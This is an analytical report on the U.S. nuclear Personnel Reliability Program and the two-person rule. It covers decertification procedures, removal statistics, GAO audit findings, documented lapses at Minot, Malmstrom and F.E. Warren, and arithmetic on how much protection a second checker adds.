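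Suppose the police arrest Lee for drunk driving. The certifying official must at least suspend her, which takes her off nuclear duties without starting her removal. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and he can extend it to a year in three-month steps. Meanwhile he consults the medical authority or investigates the incident.

If he concludes that she no longer meets the standards, he has 15 working days to give her the reasons in writing. A reviewing official, one level above him, then examines the case and may ask her for an explanation. If the reviewing official agrees, Lee loses her certification and the decision goes on her permanent record.

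Lee can return only if the reason for her removal no longer exists. After a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, she must complete intensive treatment, strictly follow an aftercare program for a year, and obtain a favorable psychological evaluation. The certifying or reviewing official must then justify her return in writing to the head of the service or agency. If that person agrees, Lee goes through the initial screening again.

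One official can suspend a technician, but removing her takes two, and only the head of the service can reinstate her. It makes sense for removal to be easier than return, since keeping a dangerous person could do far more harm than losing a good technician. But it also means that staff have a lot to lose if they are decertified.

### Why the commander decides

The Department of Defense calls the Personnel Reliability Program "the commander's program" and makes the commander exclusively accountable for deciding who is fit for duty. Doctors, investigators and supervisors advise. The department's manual doesn't explain this arrangement, but there are plausible reasons for it. A doctor may know about a prescription, an investigator about debts and a supervisor about missed shifts, and someone has to consider these together. A commander can also act on a concern the same day. And a commander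 who is solely accountable can't shift responsibility to the doctor after an accident.

Abrams reports that by 1991 the department already allowed certifying officials to remove someone for aberrant behavior without a medical authority's confirmation, which earlier rules had required.

But commanders also need people to do the work. Abrams's 1986 paper describes a company commander at an Army nuclear missile site who for three months ignored a subordinate's request for a drug-detection program. He knew he was unlikely to get replacements for his PRP staff, and he held out until the police or military authorities had arrested some of his soldiers for possession. An officer who removes a scarce technician has a gap in the roster the next morning, whereas if he keeps her, most likely nothing will happen. The reviewing official doesn't correct this bias, because he must review every removal but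 not every decision to keep someone. Inspectors examine how units run the program, but that is a much looser check.

The Energy Department runs a separate Human Reliability Program for people in its own nuclear weapons work, many of them employed by contractors. It relies less on a superior's impression. Participants must renew their certification every year, with a medical assessment that includes a psychological evaluation, and those who lose certification can ask for a hearing. This process protects employees better and produces more regular evidence about their health, but it would suit a military unit less well if a commander had to decide before the next shift whether someone could stay on duty.

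### What the removal figures show

In 1975 the PRP covered 119,625 people, and the department decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent. According to yearly figures Abrams collected, the rate peaked at 5.0 percent in 1978, was 4.9 percent in 1983, and fell to 2.6 percent in 1986. In 1990 the department decertified 1,900 of 66,510 people, or 2.9 percent. GAO stated in 1992 that for several years fewer than 4 percent of people had permanently lost certification each year, which is consistent with these figures.

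Abrams also broke down the removals from 1975 to 1990 by recorded cause:

| Recorded cause | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

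The rows add up to 66,133, which matches the yearly figures, but Abrams prints a total of 66,503. The shares here use the smaller total.

The table has no category for disloyalty or attempted sabotage. A disloyal person or would-be saboteur might be counted under another heading, but the table mostly records people with drug, alcohol, disciplinary and psychological problems. It may also understate the number with psychological problems. Abrams pointed out in 1986 that commanding officers might avoid citing a psychiatric disorder as the reason for a transfer because of the stigma.

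He attributes most of the fall in the removal rate to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. Surveys support him. Nearly 40 percent of service members aged 18 to 25 reported recent drug use in 1980, compared with about 14 percent in 1985. The removal rate stayed close to 5 percent for two years after the new policy and then dropped sharply. A plausible explanation is that testing first raised removals by catching users and later lowered them by discouraging drug use.

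Nobody can judge a personnel reliability program by its removal rate alone. Suppose that 5 percent of the people at one base are unfit and the commander finds 80 percent of them. At another base, 20 percent are unfit and the commander finds only 20 percent of them. Both bases remove 4 percent of their people, but the first is left with 1 percent who are unfit and the second with 16 percent. A high rate can come from a vigilant commander or from poor screening at entry, and a low one from good recruits or from a commander who doesn't look. To tell these apart, an inspector would need an independent measure of how many people are unfit. Random drug tests can provide one for drug use, but no such test exists for most other causes of unfitness.

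Abrams overreads the figures when he concludes from the 1,900 removals in 1990 that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, because those removals were spread over a year. If each person had been unfit for six months before removal, about 950 of these unfit people would have been serving on an average day, plus an unknown number whom nobody ever found. Some of the 1,900 were merely negligent or poorly motivated.

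Abrams's series ends in 1990, just before the force shrank considerably. The services must still report their totals and removals every February, but the department has changed the categories. Financial trouble, security violations and sexual harassment are now listed separately, so comparing removals by cause would be difficult even with the later figures.

### What GAO found at four sites

In a review from November 1990 to February 1992, GAO's auditors visited only four nuclear-capable sites because the department told them it was already rewriting its directive. Their findings therefore show how the program could go wrong, but not how often it did. A 1989 contractor study had found most of the same problems.

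Certifying officials had little guidance on how recent or serious a person's bad behavior had to be to disqualify them. At three sites, the auditors read personnel and medical files and found certified people with convictions for drunk driving or a history of drug use before they joined. At one site, 6 of 54 personnel files recorded such drug use. One of the six did not include which illegal drugs the person had used or how often, but his medical file showed that he had admitted using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. That might well be forgivable in an adult ten years later, but no file recorded why the official had accepted it, so nobody could check the official's reasoning.

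The Army repeated its background investigations every five years for soldiers and civilians in critical positions. The Air Force did so only for its military personnel in those positions. The Navy had no such requirement, so it relied on what people at each base happened to notice. Some sites gave no formal training to the monitors who ran the program day to day and gathered information from hospitals, clinics and personnel offices.

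The Pentagon's assistant for nuclear matters told GAO that reports from peers rarely helped alert supervisors to a problem. The directive in force at the time didn't require staff to report on their peers.

GAO illustrates this with two cases from an August 1991 Navy report, without giving names. The first appears to be about Patrick Jelly, the young Marine at Bangor. Fellow servicemen told investigators that they hadn't reported his talk of suicide and reincarnation because he was always "joking around".

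The second man killed three people and then himself. His peers knew that he drank too much, carried an unauthorized handgun, and said he would have no problem killing anyone, but none of this reached his PRP supervisors. The Navy concluded that continuing evaluation had clearly failed. The man appears to have been Shyam David Drizpaul, a 23-year-old fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan*. According to Abrams, Drizpaul shot two crewmates in their living quarters in January 1990, killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, and shot himself in a motel. He had claimed to be a trained assassin. The identification rests on the similarities between the two accounts, although GAO dates the incidents in the Navy's report to 1989. A lawyer for Drizpaul's family disputed the official account and claimed that he had been murdered.

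In both cases, colleagues had seen the signs. Jelly's colleagues took them for humor, and Drizpaul's may have done the same or may not have wanted a shipmate to lose his job. Such signs are harder to judge than mistakes in a technical procedure, because colleagues have no checklist for how a bored 18-year-old should talk in a guard tower.

GAO thought the department's draft directive would deal with these weaknesses if the services carried it out properly. The draft required formal training for the people who ran the program, written reasons for decisions about potentially disqualifying information, and a new investigation of everyone every five years. Members also had to report their peers, and failing to do so could count against them. The final directive, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)*, replaced a version from December 1985.

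The current manual keeps the duty to report and the five-year investigations, but the department has gone back to relying on judgment about past drug use. The draft would have accepted experimental use of marijuana up to six times before joining. The manual sets no number and leaves the decision to the certifying official, with medical advice. It is hard to know whether peers now report concerns more often, because the recommended form for the annual report has rows for the causes of removals but none for who reported the problem.

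Stricter administration also has drawbacks. After a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, Major General Garrett Harencak of the Air Staff said the program had become "overly bureaucratic" and consumed a lot of resources. He linked this to people's desire to pass inspections, *A Healthy Crew* in Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The 2015 manual forbids the services from adding their own requirements, and the Department of the Air Force tells officials not to remove people solely to avoid risk, presumably because some officials had been doing so.

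### Ten dangerous people in ten thousand

Because dangerous people are rare, even a careful certifying official can flag more safe people than dangerous ones. Consider a hypothetical program that covers 10,000 people, of whom 10 are dangerous. Screening catches 80 percent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 4 percent of the rest. Nobody knows the real numbers.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
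|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not dangerous | 400 | 9,590 | 9,990 |
| Total | 408 | 9,592 | 10,000 |

The screening catches 8 of the 10 dangerous people but also flags about 400 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of its flags are wrong. This happens even with a method that sounds accurate, because harmless people far outnumber dangerous ones. For half the flags to be right, the screening could wrongly flag only 8 of the 9,990 harmless people, or 0.08 percent. Interviews and file reviews are unlikely to be that precise.

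Screening is still worth doing, because it reduces the proportion of dangerous people from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,800 among those cleared. But 400 harmless people lose their jobs, or at least come under suspicion, and two dangerous people are certified as reliable, which may lead their colleagues to trust them more.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If the official suspends all 408 people and gives them another, independent test of the same accuracy, about 16 harmless people and 6 dangerous ones will fail again, so more than a quarter of those who lose certification will be dangerous. But the second test will also wrongly clear one or two of the dangerous people the first one caught, so about four will keep their certification instead of two. Suspension should therefore be separate from decertification, so that the official can suspend people on weak evidence,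 since they can come back, and wait for better evidence before removing them. In practice the second check will be less useful than in this example, because it draws on many of the same files and the same people's opinions.

The example also assumes that all dangerous people are equally easy to find. Screening might catch 80 percent of heavy drinkers, but that rate is surely optimistic for deliberate saboteurs who pay their bills and keep their tempers. There may be little for screeners to find. After Tommy Metcalf, the *Alaska* technician, murdered an elderly couple in 1989, the Navy reviewed his records and, according to Abrams, reportedly found no problem with how it had screened him.

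Peer reports have the same base-rate problem. Many young servicemen joke about killing and very few kill anyone, so a report of such talk is weak evidence of danger. It can still justify a conversation or a short suspension. But if reports lead to suspension too readily, people will stop reporting their friends and may stop reporting their own problems.

### Does fear of removal keep people from seeking help?

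On paper, staff who ask for help have little to fear. Air Force rules prohibit using removal from the program as the basis for disciplinary action. The 445th Airlift Wing's *P.T.S.D*, an article that encourages airmen to seek treatment, says that treatment may lead to a temporary suspension from reliability-program duties, but that the commander does not receive the diagnosis when a clinician recommends limits on a patient's duties.

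When a member of the personnel reliability program (PRP) seeks treatment after a personal trauma, the medical authority must keep the event itself confidential but has to tell the certifying official, who may see the member at work every day, about any diagnosis and treatment that may affect reliability. In a first-person account in Task & Purpose, an airman describes a notice that usually signals a mental health problem being emailed to the commander, the deputy commander, the supervisor and two others. The airman was mortified, partly because some of the recipients wrote the airman's annual evaluations, and thought that seeking help was even harder for people whose jobs involve flying or carrying a firearm.

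PRP members have an incentive to stay silent about mental health problems. A technician with mild depression who goes to the clinic may well be suspended, and her colleagues will notice that she is off the roster. If she says nothing, there is a good chance nobody will find out. But one airman's account and an argument from incentives don't show how many members avoid treatment, or whether they do so more often than other service members.

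The department can't keep all treatment secret from commanders, because somebody on a sedating drug might then keep working with weapons. But it already makes one exception, for victims of sexual assault who choose a confidential form of reporting. The medical authority can recommend suspending a victim without telling the certifying official what happened. The department could extend this to other kinds of treatment, so that the clinic would tell the official only that a member should stand down for a few weeks. The objection is that the commander would then suspend people on a doctor's word, without the facts he needs for a decision that is supposed to be his alone.

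## Documented lapses in the nuclear forces

Four cases that became public between 2007 and 2018 show how far nuclear units can drift from their own rules. All four happened at the three U.S. Air Force bases that operate land-based missiles: Minot in North Dakota, Malmstrom in Montana and F.E. Warren in Wyoming. In one case, a whole chain of crews skipped the same check. In another, missile officers relaxed a rule out of habit. In the third, launch officers covered for one another, and in the fourth, screening failed to find drug users.

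### Six warheads nobody looked for

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody at either base knew the warheads were aboard. The Air Force classified its full report. The best public account is the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a task force led by Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff.

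The Air Force was flying cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale after removing their warheads. Each flight carried twelve missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. For one flight, Minot's munitions staff decided to replace one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles contained parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day. Those documents still listed the replaced pylon, and nobody had removed the warheads from its missiles.

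The Air Force had procedures to catch this kind of mistake. A cruise missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without, so four groups in turn had to verify what the missiles contained: the breakout crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew that towed the pylons away, the crew chief at the aircraft, and the aircrew. None of the four followed the procedure. An officer on the bomber's crew came closest to catching the error, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the aircrew inspected only one of the two pylons, the one with the inert missiles. The weapons then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours until a convoy crew came to unload them, followed the procedure, and found the warheads.

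Welch's task force traced the failure to shortcuts that had become normal over the years. The first check should take about 45 minutes, and nothing else may happen in the building until it is finished. To save time, crews had got used to doing other work during the check, and that day they were hitching up the trailer while it was going on. Inert pylons used to be marked with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, although it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some people the task force interviewed did not think "verify" on their checklist meant going to look.

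The four checks gave less protection than their number suggests. Each crew could assume that the one before it had looked, and all of them believed the missiles were inert, so whatever misled one crew was likely to mislead the rest. The check itself was sound, since it worked the first time anyone carried it out.

The case also exposes a gap in the two-person rule, which people apply only to things they know are nuclear weapons. Several people handled the missiles at each stage, so perhaps nobody at Minot was ever alone with a warhead. But during the nine hours at Barksdale, nobody could have been enforcing a no-lone zone around the warheads, because nobody knew they were there.

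Inspectors had also missed the drift. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that a nuclear readiness inspection could require a unit to prepare only one aircraft, and that Welch told senators the scope of inspections had become "too thin".

His task force made 16 recommendations. The practical ones included restoring the signed handovers, storing nuclear and inert missiles in separate buildings, and requiring the wing commander's approval before any such missile left the storage area. The Air Force issued new handling instructions. Its civilian secretary and chief of staff resigned in June 2008 over this and other incidents, and that October the service announced a new Global Strike Command to control all its nuclear bombers and missiles, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of released government documents. The Defense Science Board reviewed the matter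 again about three and a half years after the flight and found progress but also some serious remaining problems, as Kristensen recounts in *Defense Science Board*. It now recommended fewer inspections, which suggests that the Air Force had overcorrected for inspecting too little.

### Doors left open during naps

The blast door must stay shut while one launch officer sleeps, so that nobody else can reach the one who is awake. In October 2013, the Associated Press's *Air Force Officers Trusted With Nuke Launch Keys Left Blast Door Open* revealed that the Air Force had punished two crews that year for leaving the door open.

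At Minot in April, an officer left the door open to collect food from the site's chef while his partner was on an authorized sleep break. He forfeited $2,246 of pay a month for two months, according to *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (Starr, 2013). The other officer admitted to similar misconduct "on a few occasions" and received a letter of admonishment.

At Malmstrom in May, a maintenance worker entered a launch center, realized that the crew's deputy commander was asleep with the door open, and reported it. The deputy at first denied it but later confessed and said that her crew commander had encouraged her to lie. The commander forfeited $3,045 a month for two months and faced a board that could discharge him. The deputy received a reprimand.

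Officials with direct knowledge of missile operations told the Associated Press that crews had broken the blast-door rule many more times without being caught, and the Minot officer's admission supports their account. Yet the Air Force had punished no other blast-door cases in at least two years, so the number of punishments is almost worthless as a measure of how often crews broke the rule. The requirement did not change. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, then head of Global Strike Command, said he wasn't aware of the problem being any different from before, and added that the Air Force would not tolerate it now.

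The habit is easy to understand. The door weighed several tons and was there partly to protect the crew from a nuclear strike, which few young officers in 2013 expected. Each time an officer left it open for a few minutes to fetch dinner and came to no harm, the rule looked more like a formality.

These lapses should worry anyone who relies on two-person control, because the crews met its requirements. Both officers were trained and certified, and each had a duty to report the other. At Malmstrom, they agreed to lie instead. Someone outside the crew, who gained nothing from the nap, reported them.

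Crews do sometimes report their own lapses, at least when the lapse is innocent and nobody has to report a colleague. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Procedural Violation* describes members of a Minot crew who reported that they had fallen asleep when they were supposed to be watching a container of missile codes. The codes had stayed in locked containers.

### The cheating ring at Malmstrom

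Launch officers took three written tests a month, including one on emergency war orders, the messages that direct the targeting and launch of missiles. After the Minot flight, the Air Force made the tests harder. An officer who left in 2011, cited in *High Plains Grifters* (Thompson, 2014), said this was meant to prove the force was improving, though the subject matter had hardly changed. The officer also said cheating increased as the tests got harder.

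The Air Force discovered by accident that launch officers at Malmstrom were cheating on tests. Its Office of Special Investigations was investigating drug use by officers at several bases and found test material on the phones of some Malmstrom launch officers. In January 2014 Air Force Global Strike Command announced that one officer had sent answers to 16 others. When officials then approached the entire crew force at the base, 17 more admitted that they had known about the cheating, and none of them had reported it. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that investigators thought the cheating might never have surfaced without the drug case.

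The fullest official account is the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), in which Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, Kowalski's successor, presented the results in March. Evidence from phones suggested that the cheating had run from November 2011 to November 2013. Burns (2014), in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*, reports that investigators nicknamed the four officers at the center of it "the librarians". One message contained a photograph of a classified answer. Three of the four were also under investigation for drugs.

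By the time of the briefing the inquiry had implicated 100 officers. Investigators cleared nine, the Office of Special Investigations kept nine cases, and 82 officers faced discipline. The written report, which the Air Force had finished earlier, covered 88 cases and substantiated 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks these down by what each person did:

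| Role | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got none | 3 |

Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). So about four in ten took part in the cheating or kept quiet about it, although they were all in a program that required them to report it. If the base had paired its officers at random, about one crew in six would have had two officers counted in the table.

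Few of the officers who cheated needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90 percent, and Time reports that officers averaged 95.5 percent when they retook the tests under close supervision after the scandal. They cheated because commanders used the scores to decide promotions, and only a perfect record was likely to be good enough.

Colleagues also had a reason to help. When an officer lost certification and could not go on alert, someone else had to take the shift. After the Air Force removed the accused officers, the remaining crews at Malmstrom went from eight alerts a month to ten, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*. The reliability program depends on peer reports, but anyone who reported a friend would lose the friend and have to work more alerts.

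Commanders made matters worse, although investigators concluded that none of them knew of the answer-sharing ring. Leaders had demanded very high scores "while tacitly condoning" favors for crew members who might fall short, according to the investigation report quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Report links Air Force cheating to flawed leadership* (2014). A lieutenant who saw senior officers tolerate some help could not easily tell how much was acceptable.

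### Was it only Malmstrom?

Wilson told reporters that the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at its center. At the same briefing, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said the missile force had systemic and cultural problems. These explanations are hard to reconcile, as several reporters pointed out.

Former missile officers mostly describe cheating on tests as a custom. For *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* (2014), NPR reached eight who had served over several decades, and seven admitted to some kind of cheating. Usually a senior officer looked over a junior officer's answers before the test was handed in and pointed out the wrong ones. One of the seven, Edward Warren, served at F.E. Warren Air Force Base from 2009 to 2013 and saw a lot of cheating there. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, told PBS NewsHour that he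 had known hundreds of officers on active duty and that, in his experience, all of them had cheated at one time or another. NPR's eight officers are not a representative sample, and Blair campaigned to abolish the land-based missiles, but the accounts agree, and most of the officers were admitting to their own cheating.

The Air Force's own inquiry, by contrast, found no sign of cheating when it interviewed officers at the other two bases. Wilson also had every crew member in the missile force asked, as a formal question under the PRP, whether they knew of any compromised test material. Nobody outside Malmstrom reported any. But the investigators had no phones to search at the other bases, and a serving officer who answered yes could expect to lose certification and perhaps a career. The former officers risked much less. Their account is more believable, and if they are right, a direct PRP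 question to hundreds of certified officers produced almost no true answers outside Malmstrom, where investigators already had the evidence.

Outside reviewers also missed the problem. A 2013 review, conducted while the ring was active, rated the missile force "thoroughly professional", PBS NewsHour later reported.

The Air Force removed nine commanders and other leaders at Malmstrom, and the colonel in charge of the wing resigned. The Air Force then made the tests pass/fail, with a passing mark of 90 percent and no score on record. Instead of judging crews by monthly papers, evaluators would assess them over a 17-month cycle, with written tests, a simulator session and observation on a real alert. Performance in the simulator would count for more in promotions, according to KBIA (2014). These reforms were sensible because they removed most of the reason to cheat, but they did much less to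 get officers to report misconduct. An officer who reported a colleague in 2015 would still have faced extra shifts and lost friends.

### Would people who cheat together also commit sabotage together?

The Malmstrom case is the fullest public evidence that screened people can collude for a long time, even when their job includes watching one another. Dozens of officers kept the secret for up to two years. James said that a single person speaking up could have made things very different. Five of the 79 had neither sent nor received anything, but they knew about it and kept quiet.

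Cheating on a test is weak evidence that these officers would have joined in a grave act such as misusing a missile. Nearly all of them wanted what the cheating got them, the harm seemed small, and by custom it counted as loyalty. Asking a colleague for answers was fairly safe, since the colleague had probably done the same. A saboteur who asked for help would be in extreme danger, because almost nobody would want what he was offering and one refusal would probably lead to his arrest. The former officers whom NPR interviewed also said that crews did their work correctly in the simulator every month, with instructors watching.

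The cheating is much better evidence of willingness to look away. Someone who wants to tamper with a component may not need an accomplice. A partner who won't mention a ten-minute absence, a skipped step or a seal that looks slightly wrong may be enough, and that partner can believe he is doing an ordinary favor. The Malmstrom officers had done one another this kind of favor for years. The cheating also gave them secrets about one another, which a determined person could have used to pressure a reluctant partner.

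Malmstrom should therefore raise the estimated risk of an active conspiracy only a little, but it should greatly raise the estimated risk that a second person stays silent about something odd.

### LSD at F.E. Warren

In May 2018 the Associated Press's *Security Troops At Nuclear Missile Base Took LSD* described a drug ring among airmen at F.E. Warren who guarded missiles but did not launch them. It relied mostly on court-martial records that the agency obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. From spring 2015 to early 2016, Airman First Class Nickolos Harris gave LSD to fellow airmen at parties in Denver and elsewhere. Some also took cocaine and ecstasy. Most of those involved belonged to two squadrons responsible for defending the weapons and the missile complex. The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen. Courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD and acquitted two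 others. Harris received a 12-month jail sentence.

The Air Force did not accuse anyone of using drugs on duty, and a spokesman said multiple checks kept impaired airmen from starting a shift. But it isn't clear how long before their shifts the airmen had taken LSD. One airman, Kyle Morrison, admitted that while on LSD he could not have responded if the base had recalled him for a nuclear security emergency.

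Screening, drug tests and colleagues should all have exposed the ring. Morrison had used LSD in high school, which could have kept him out of the Air Force, but he said his recruiter told him to lie about it. The drug tests could not have caught LSD because the Pentagon had dropped it from the standard panel in December 2006. According to an internal memo from that time, it did so because laboratories had found four positive samples in 2.1 million over three years. Dropping the test was a defensible way to save money, but anyone who learned of the change knew the standard test would not detect LSD. The colleagues best placed to notice the drug use were at the same parties.

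The ring fell apart because, in March 2016, one member posted a video of himself smoking marijuana. Harris's first rule for a gathering in late 2015 had been to stay off social media. Investigators questioned Morrison, who confessed and became an informant, and the Air Force said that this produced admissible evidence against ten others. A month before the investigation became public, the deputy secretary of defense had visited the base and watched Harris's squadron demonstrate how it would retake a captured missile silo, without noticing anything wrong.

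Drug use among nuclear guards goes back at least to the early 1970s, when Blair served at Malmstrom. He told the Center for Public Integrity, for its article *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*, that he used to listen to the guards' radio traffic and that they often discussed where to find bags of marijuana hidden near the silos.

Investigators exposed both this ring and the one at Malmstrom quickly once they had a phone or a frightened witness. At Malmstrom, 17 officers who had never come forward admitted what they knew when asked. Loyalty among peers seems to keep officers from reporting one another despite a general duty to do so, but it does much less to keep them silent when an investigator has evidence. That is a reason to give outsiders the power to investigate, and to expect less from rules that require friends to report one another.

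### Why a clean record proves little

In the Air Force's defense, no unauthorized launch or detonation of a US nuclear weapon is publicly known. After each of the missile-force scandals, officials stressed that no weapon had been at risk because other protections remained in place. An intruder heading for an open blast door would have had to get past armed patrols, cameras and the controlled building above. Wilson said that the missile force relies on redundancy and teamwork because nobody can eliminate human error. People inside the Air Force caught several of the lapses: the convoy crew at Barksdale, the maintenance worker at Malmstrom, and the investigators who searched the phones. In April 2013 the service took 19 launch officers at Minot off duty for weeks of retraining, according to Associated Press (2013). Welch's task force, which was harsh about nearly everything else, accepted that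 the only damage from the 2007 flight was to confidence and careers.

The overlapping layers deserve credit, because no single failure in these cases led to disaster. But the layers had problems of their own. The Air Force excused the open doors partly by pointing to the guards above ground, and that same summer a security team at Malmstrom failed an exercise in responding to the capture of a silo, as MacDonald (2014) notes in *U.S. ICBM Force*. Two years later, some of the guards at F.E. Warren were taking LSD. People in each layer can assume that the others will hold, and if enough of them do, the protection is weaker than it appears.

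The clean record is even weaker evidence about the two-person rule in particular. The rule's hardest task is stopping someone who wants to misuse a weapon, and none of the people in these four cases is known to have wanted that. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people have seriously tried, which nobody outside the government knows and perhaps nobody inside does either. Suppose the safeguard was so weak that an insider who tried had an even chance of success. With one attempt since the 1950s, the record would still be clean half the time. With five attempts, it would be clean only about 3 percent of the time, so a clean record would be good evidence that the safeguard was stronger than that. With no attempts, it would be clean whether or not the rule existed. The rule may deserve credit for deterring some people from trying, but nobody can count attempts that never happened.

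Even if attempts had failed, it would be hard to know which safeguard stopped them. A launch needs codes as well as two officers, and other crews can cancel it. Measuring what the second person adds would require comparing weapons with the same locks and guards, some under two-person control and some not, which no responsible commander would allow.

The public record also overrepresents failures, because errors that a partner catches are fixed without press coverage, while errors that partners miss often lead to an investigation. In May 2014 the chief of a three-person maintenance team at F.E. Warren took a step that was not in his technical instructions and caused about $1.8 million in damage to a missile. His two teammates did not prevent the error. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Strike Command completes accident investigation* reports that the service decertified and retrained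 all three airmen before returning them to duty. Nobody has published how many such errors colleagues do prevent, so the known failures probably make the rule look worse at catching honest mistakes than it is.

The four cases are also getting old, as their events took place between 2007 and 2016. Air Force officials say the missile force has since recovered. They may well be right, but the Air Force was also confident in the force while the Malmstrom ring was sharing test answers.

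No unauthorized nuclear detonation is known from before or after the two-person rule was adopted, so the absence of detonations can't show how much of the safety since then is due to the rule. Before the rule, by Fred Iklé's account, a single airman could sometimes get at a weapon. The force was smaller then and the period was short, so the early record is not an argument for dropping the rule.

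## When a second person adds protection

Nobody can experiment with two-person control of real nuclear weapons, so estimates of how much protection the second person adds must come from elsewhere. Simple arithmetic shows what that protection depends on, and some measurements come from hospitals, where nurses have checked one another's work for decades.

### What independence is worth

Suppose each of two people mistakenly approves one bad action in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, both will approve the same bad action with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the failure rate with one person.

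Real pairs rarely do so well, because some things mislead or pressure both people at once. If a tenth of each person's failures come from a cause they share, the probability that both fail is about

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108.

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is the chance that two separate mistakes coincide. The total is nearly eleven times the figure for independent checks. Two people are still about nine times safer than one, but when the first person gets it wrong, the second also does about 11 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

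The same calculation for other shares gives the following numbers of wrong approvals per million bad requests. One person alone would wrongly approve 10,000. The last column assumes that a shared cause affects all three people.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 50% | 5,025 | 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 |

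Adding people does little to prevent failures that have a common cause. When a tenth of failures have a common cause, adding a third person reduces wrong approvals only from 1,081 to 1,001. Keeping two people and halving that share would reduce them to about 590.

Two people can fail together because one defers to the other's judgment, as when a junior assumes that a senior must be right. They may also believe the same wrong fact, as at Minot, where all four crews thought the missiles were inert, or both want to finish before the shift ends. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organization, distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind from errors caused by the task. A second person helps most with the first kind, because two people seldom have the same lapse at the same time. Errors of the second kind, such as misreading a poorly displayed decimal point, may well catch both people.

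### Can adding people make things worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies accidents in nuclear organizations, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways extra people can backfire.

Adding people can fail to improve safety for three reasons. The first is common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats the whole system. A second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, one guard who secretly works for the attackers could defeat the whole system, and each added guard raises the chance of hiring such a person. The second is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect somebody else to act. The third is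 overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take on more dangerous work and cancel out the added safety.

All three problems apply to a second person beside a weapon, though not equally. The second person is another potential saboteur, but the first is supposed to be watching them. Shirking is probably the greater worry, since each can assume that the other is paying attention.

Whether these effects outweigh the benefit depends on their size. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that no public data showed how strong they were and that Sagan's example of shirking relied on assumed numbers. In that example, one guard alone is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn found it more plausible that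 each added guard would multiply every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, in which case total protection rises well above the peak in Sagan's example and never collapses.

Even on Sagan's harsher numbers, a second guard adds protection. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, as Bunn's curves appear to assume, a lone guard stops 75 percent of attacks. Two guards whose effectiveness drops to 60 percent each because of shirking stop 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. Without shirking they would stop about 94 percent, so shirking removes about half the gain. The pair does worse than the lone guard only if each partner's effectiveness falls below 50 percent. A third guard adds nothing. Sagan's argument is therefore a better reason to be careful about large teams than to give up on pairs.

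Bunn added that a very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, while a larger one can keep two people present wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Having more guards can also strengthen their resolve. Guards at some American power plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned.

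*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to test the three mechanisms at a site that keeps hiring guards until security seems adequate. Only common-cause failure reduced security on its own, because there were too many guards for managers to supervise and infiltrators got in. In the reported runs, shirking alone wasted guards, and overcompensation alone left the site with little margin for trouble. Expanding supervision along with the guard force prevented the collapse in security.

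That conclusion is sensible, but the simulation can't establish how strong the effects are, because its numbers are also assumptions, and some are severe. For example, guards in a force 20 percent larger than needed are only 70 percent effective, which leaves the force with 84 percent of the strength it needs. With those numbers, shirking makes adding guards backfire over a certain range, and the site would need about 75 percent more guards than the original requirement to recover.

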